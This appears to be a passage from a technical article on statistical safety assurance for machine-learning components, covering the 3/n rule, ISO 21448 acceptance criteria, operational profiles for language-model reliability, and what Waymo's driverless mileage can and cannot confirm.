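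This is a good defence of the ten requirements as a set but a poor one of the limit for images on its own. A component that missed 10% of signs would fail the check against the original limit, however well it did on separate images. But clustered failures are worse than random ones, so a network can meet the limit for images and still miss the target by a wide margin. Pai's argument that the requirements meet the target "by construction" relies on random failures falling between the best and worst cases. The 10% limit is a useful goal for the people training the network, but meeting it is not evidence that the system finds enough signs.

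Another requirement limits misses in a single sequence to 18.7% of images, or about two in 12. This limit could in principle catch clustering, but a network with a 10% miss rate and fully independent errors would miss three or more images in about 11% of sequences. Developers therefore can't apply it to every sequence, and they would need a separate limit on how often long runs of misses occur.

The simplest way to avoid the assumption is to count missed signs instead of missed images. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would confirm the target with 95% confidence. Confirming it with 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500. Errors could cluster within an approach without affecting these figures, but the approaches themselves would have to be independent. A hundred aircraft passing the same sign in the same fog would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent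 approaches.

Such a test would be practical for this system. If an aircraft passes two signs per four-hour flight, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would pass 150,000 signs a year and could collect 15,000 approaches in about five weeks. The detector could run without alerting the pilots, and engineers could check its answers against an airport map. For a hazardous failure condition, whose limit is 10,000 times stricter, the same test would take about 1,000 years.

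### Acceptance criteria and validation targets for cars

In aviation, the severity of a failure condition determines its numeric limit. ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, leaves more of the choice of limit to the developer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the standard as a framework for arguing that such hazards do not create unreasonable risk.

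An acceptance criterion defines how much risk is tolerable. For example, a carmaker might decide that an automated car must cause no more injuries per hour than a careful human driver. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of hours of driving without a certain kind of dangerous behaviour.

Suppose that a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and the carmaker will accept one resulting injury in 100 million hours. Another car is close behind in one case in ten. One in ten of those drivers fails to stop in time, and one in ten of the collisions injures someone. These figures are invented. The highest acceptable rate of false braking is then:

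10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour

The 3/n rule turns this into a validation target of 300,000 hours without false braking. If the carmaker had counted injuries instead, it would have needed 300 million hours.

This multiplication does not assume independence, because each figure is a share of the cases left by the one before. But the shares must come from the conditions in which the car brakes falsely. If false braking happens mainly in heavy rain, half the drivers behind might fail to stop. The acceptable rate of false braking would then be five times lower, and the target would rise to 1.5 million hours.

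ISO 21448 also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers can test each known scenario on a track or in simulation. A long drive on ordinary roads gives some evidence about how often the car will meet a hazard nobody has listed.

A validation target for a whole car doesn't directly give a limit for the neural network inside it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for the risks of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill that gap. Another specification, ISO/TS 5083, brings the car standards together for automated driving.

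### Reliability estimates from operational profiles

Pai starts with a limit for the aircraft and works down to the network, while other researchers use a network's test results to estimate how often it will fail in service. Dong and colleagues published a framework in 2023 that does this for machine-learning components in autonomous systems. Chen and colleagues object that the framework deals mainly with pre-deployment evidence and doesn't fully explain how the estimate fits into a safety case for the whole system.

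Recent work extends the approach to language models, whose operational profile is much harder to define. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that, in the evaluation for *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another.

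The model would answer about 84% of a user's questions correctly if 80% of them resembled the easier set, and about 62% if 80% resembled the harder set. The mixes in the original evaluation were also illustrative, since nobody had measured what real users ask.

Records of use can help, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* lists several gaps in them. Important tasks may be rare, privacy rules may limit what a company can store, and the users who report mistakes may not be typical.

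*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) includes some of this uncertainty in the calculation. It divides the inputs to a group of cooperating language models into categories by difficulty, estimates the probability of failure on demand for each, and combines the estimates using a range of possible operational profiles. The method for finding this range is the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of the M demands in a log belong to a category, the category's true share lies between:

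m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

The assessor chooses s, often 1 or 2, according to how cautious they want to be. Suppose that s is 2 and a log of 998 demands contains none of a certain kind. That kind could then make up anywhere from 0 to 0.2% of demands. If the system fails on half of the demands of that kind, they could add up to one failure per 1,000 demands, whereas an estimate based only on the log would add none.

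An extra one failure in 1,000 demands would matter little against a target of one in 100, but it would be five times Pai's limit of one in 5,000. The method is therefore more useful for showing that a log is too short than for confirming that a strict target has been met. It also depends on the assessor thinking of the missing category.

The type of failure matters as well as the number. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in an automated car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, engineers record 50,000 decisions and find two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the engineers had recorded only the total of four failures, the number of missed dangers could be anything from zero to four, and the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate could be anywhere from 6 × 10⁻⁵ (for none) to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ (for four).

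Salako and Muhammad found that even pessimistic assumptions about such records can lead an assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They treat each decision as independent for most of their analysis, but acknowledge that this is "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions can be linked. They therefore recommend checking how much the result changes without the independence assumption.

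### What driverless mileage can confirm

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has far more operating data than any of these studies. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

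Injury crashes are common enough for this mileage to give a precise result. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance could change the 180 by about 26 either way, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. The human figure is harder to establish because it has to come from similar roads and count crashes in the same way. If the true figure were only 800, the reduction would still be 78%.

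The mileage is much less informative about deaths. If the cars had been involved in no fatal crashes in 270 million miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so even this would not have shown that the cars were better. With one fatal crash, the limit would rise to about 1.8.

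At an average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. If no failures of a given kind occurred in that time, the upper limit on their rate would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 20 times the 10⁻⁸ per hour that ISO 26262 uses for hardware at its highest level, which would take 6 billion miles to confirm.

These figures apply to the whole system, including the sensors, the conventional software, the brakes and the reactions of other drivers. A pedestrian detector could miss one image in ten in a very safe car, as long as later images or other sensors made up for its mistakes. The crash rate therefore doesn't show that the detector meets a numeric limit, or that it would be safe in a car without those other sensors. It is better evidence that the car meets an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, because such a criterion concerns the harm the whole car causes.

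A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so these events would not raise its injury-crash rate.

Companies can count such events separately, but someone has to decide which ones were failures. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a safety monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the failure count depends partly on the simulation.

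### Software updates and new conditions

The freeway incidents also show why engineers can't assume a safety record will hold in new conditions. Most miles driven on city streets provide no evidence about how a car behaves at a freeway closure. A company that adds snowy cities or faster roads needs enough miles in those conditions to support a separate safety claim for them.

Several cars entering the closure may also reflect a single fault, because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake in the same place. One road layout can therefore produce a group of failures in a day. The 3/n rule treats every mile as an independent trial, which is too optimistic when many cars drive the same streets.

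Updates cause a further problem because a large mileage total usually combines many versions of the software. If the 270 million miles were divided equally among ten versions, the latest would have only 27 million, and the upper limit on the rate of any kind of failure that had not occurred would be ten times higher. Developers who retrain a network would find it particularly hard to justify an exception to Daniels and Tudor's rule that a change restarts the count.

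A new version usually has much in common with the last one, so discarding all the earlier miles would waste useful evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe recent work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry some confidence over from one version to the next. One variant of the method assumes that the update is an improvement. Developers would need separate evidence for this, which they could get by running both versions on the same recorded journeys and checking every case where the new one did worse.

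Another approach, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping", is to release a new version in stages. A few cars use it first, and each period of safe driving supports a cautious prediction about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor who starts out knowing almost nothing shows why the stages need to be short. After a million miles without a serious failure, the chance of one is about 9% over the next 100,000 miles and 50% over the next million.
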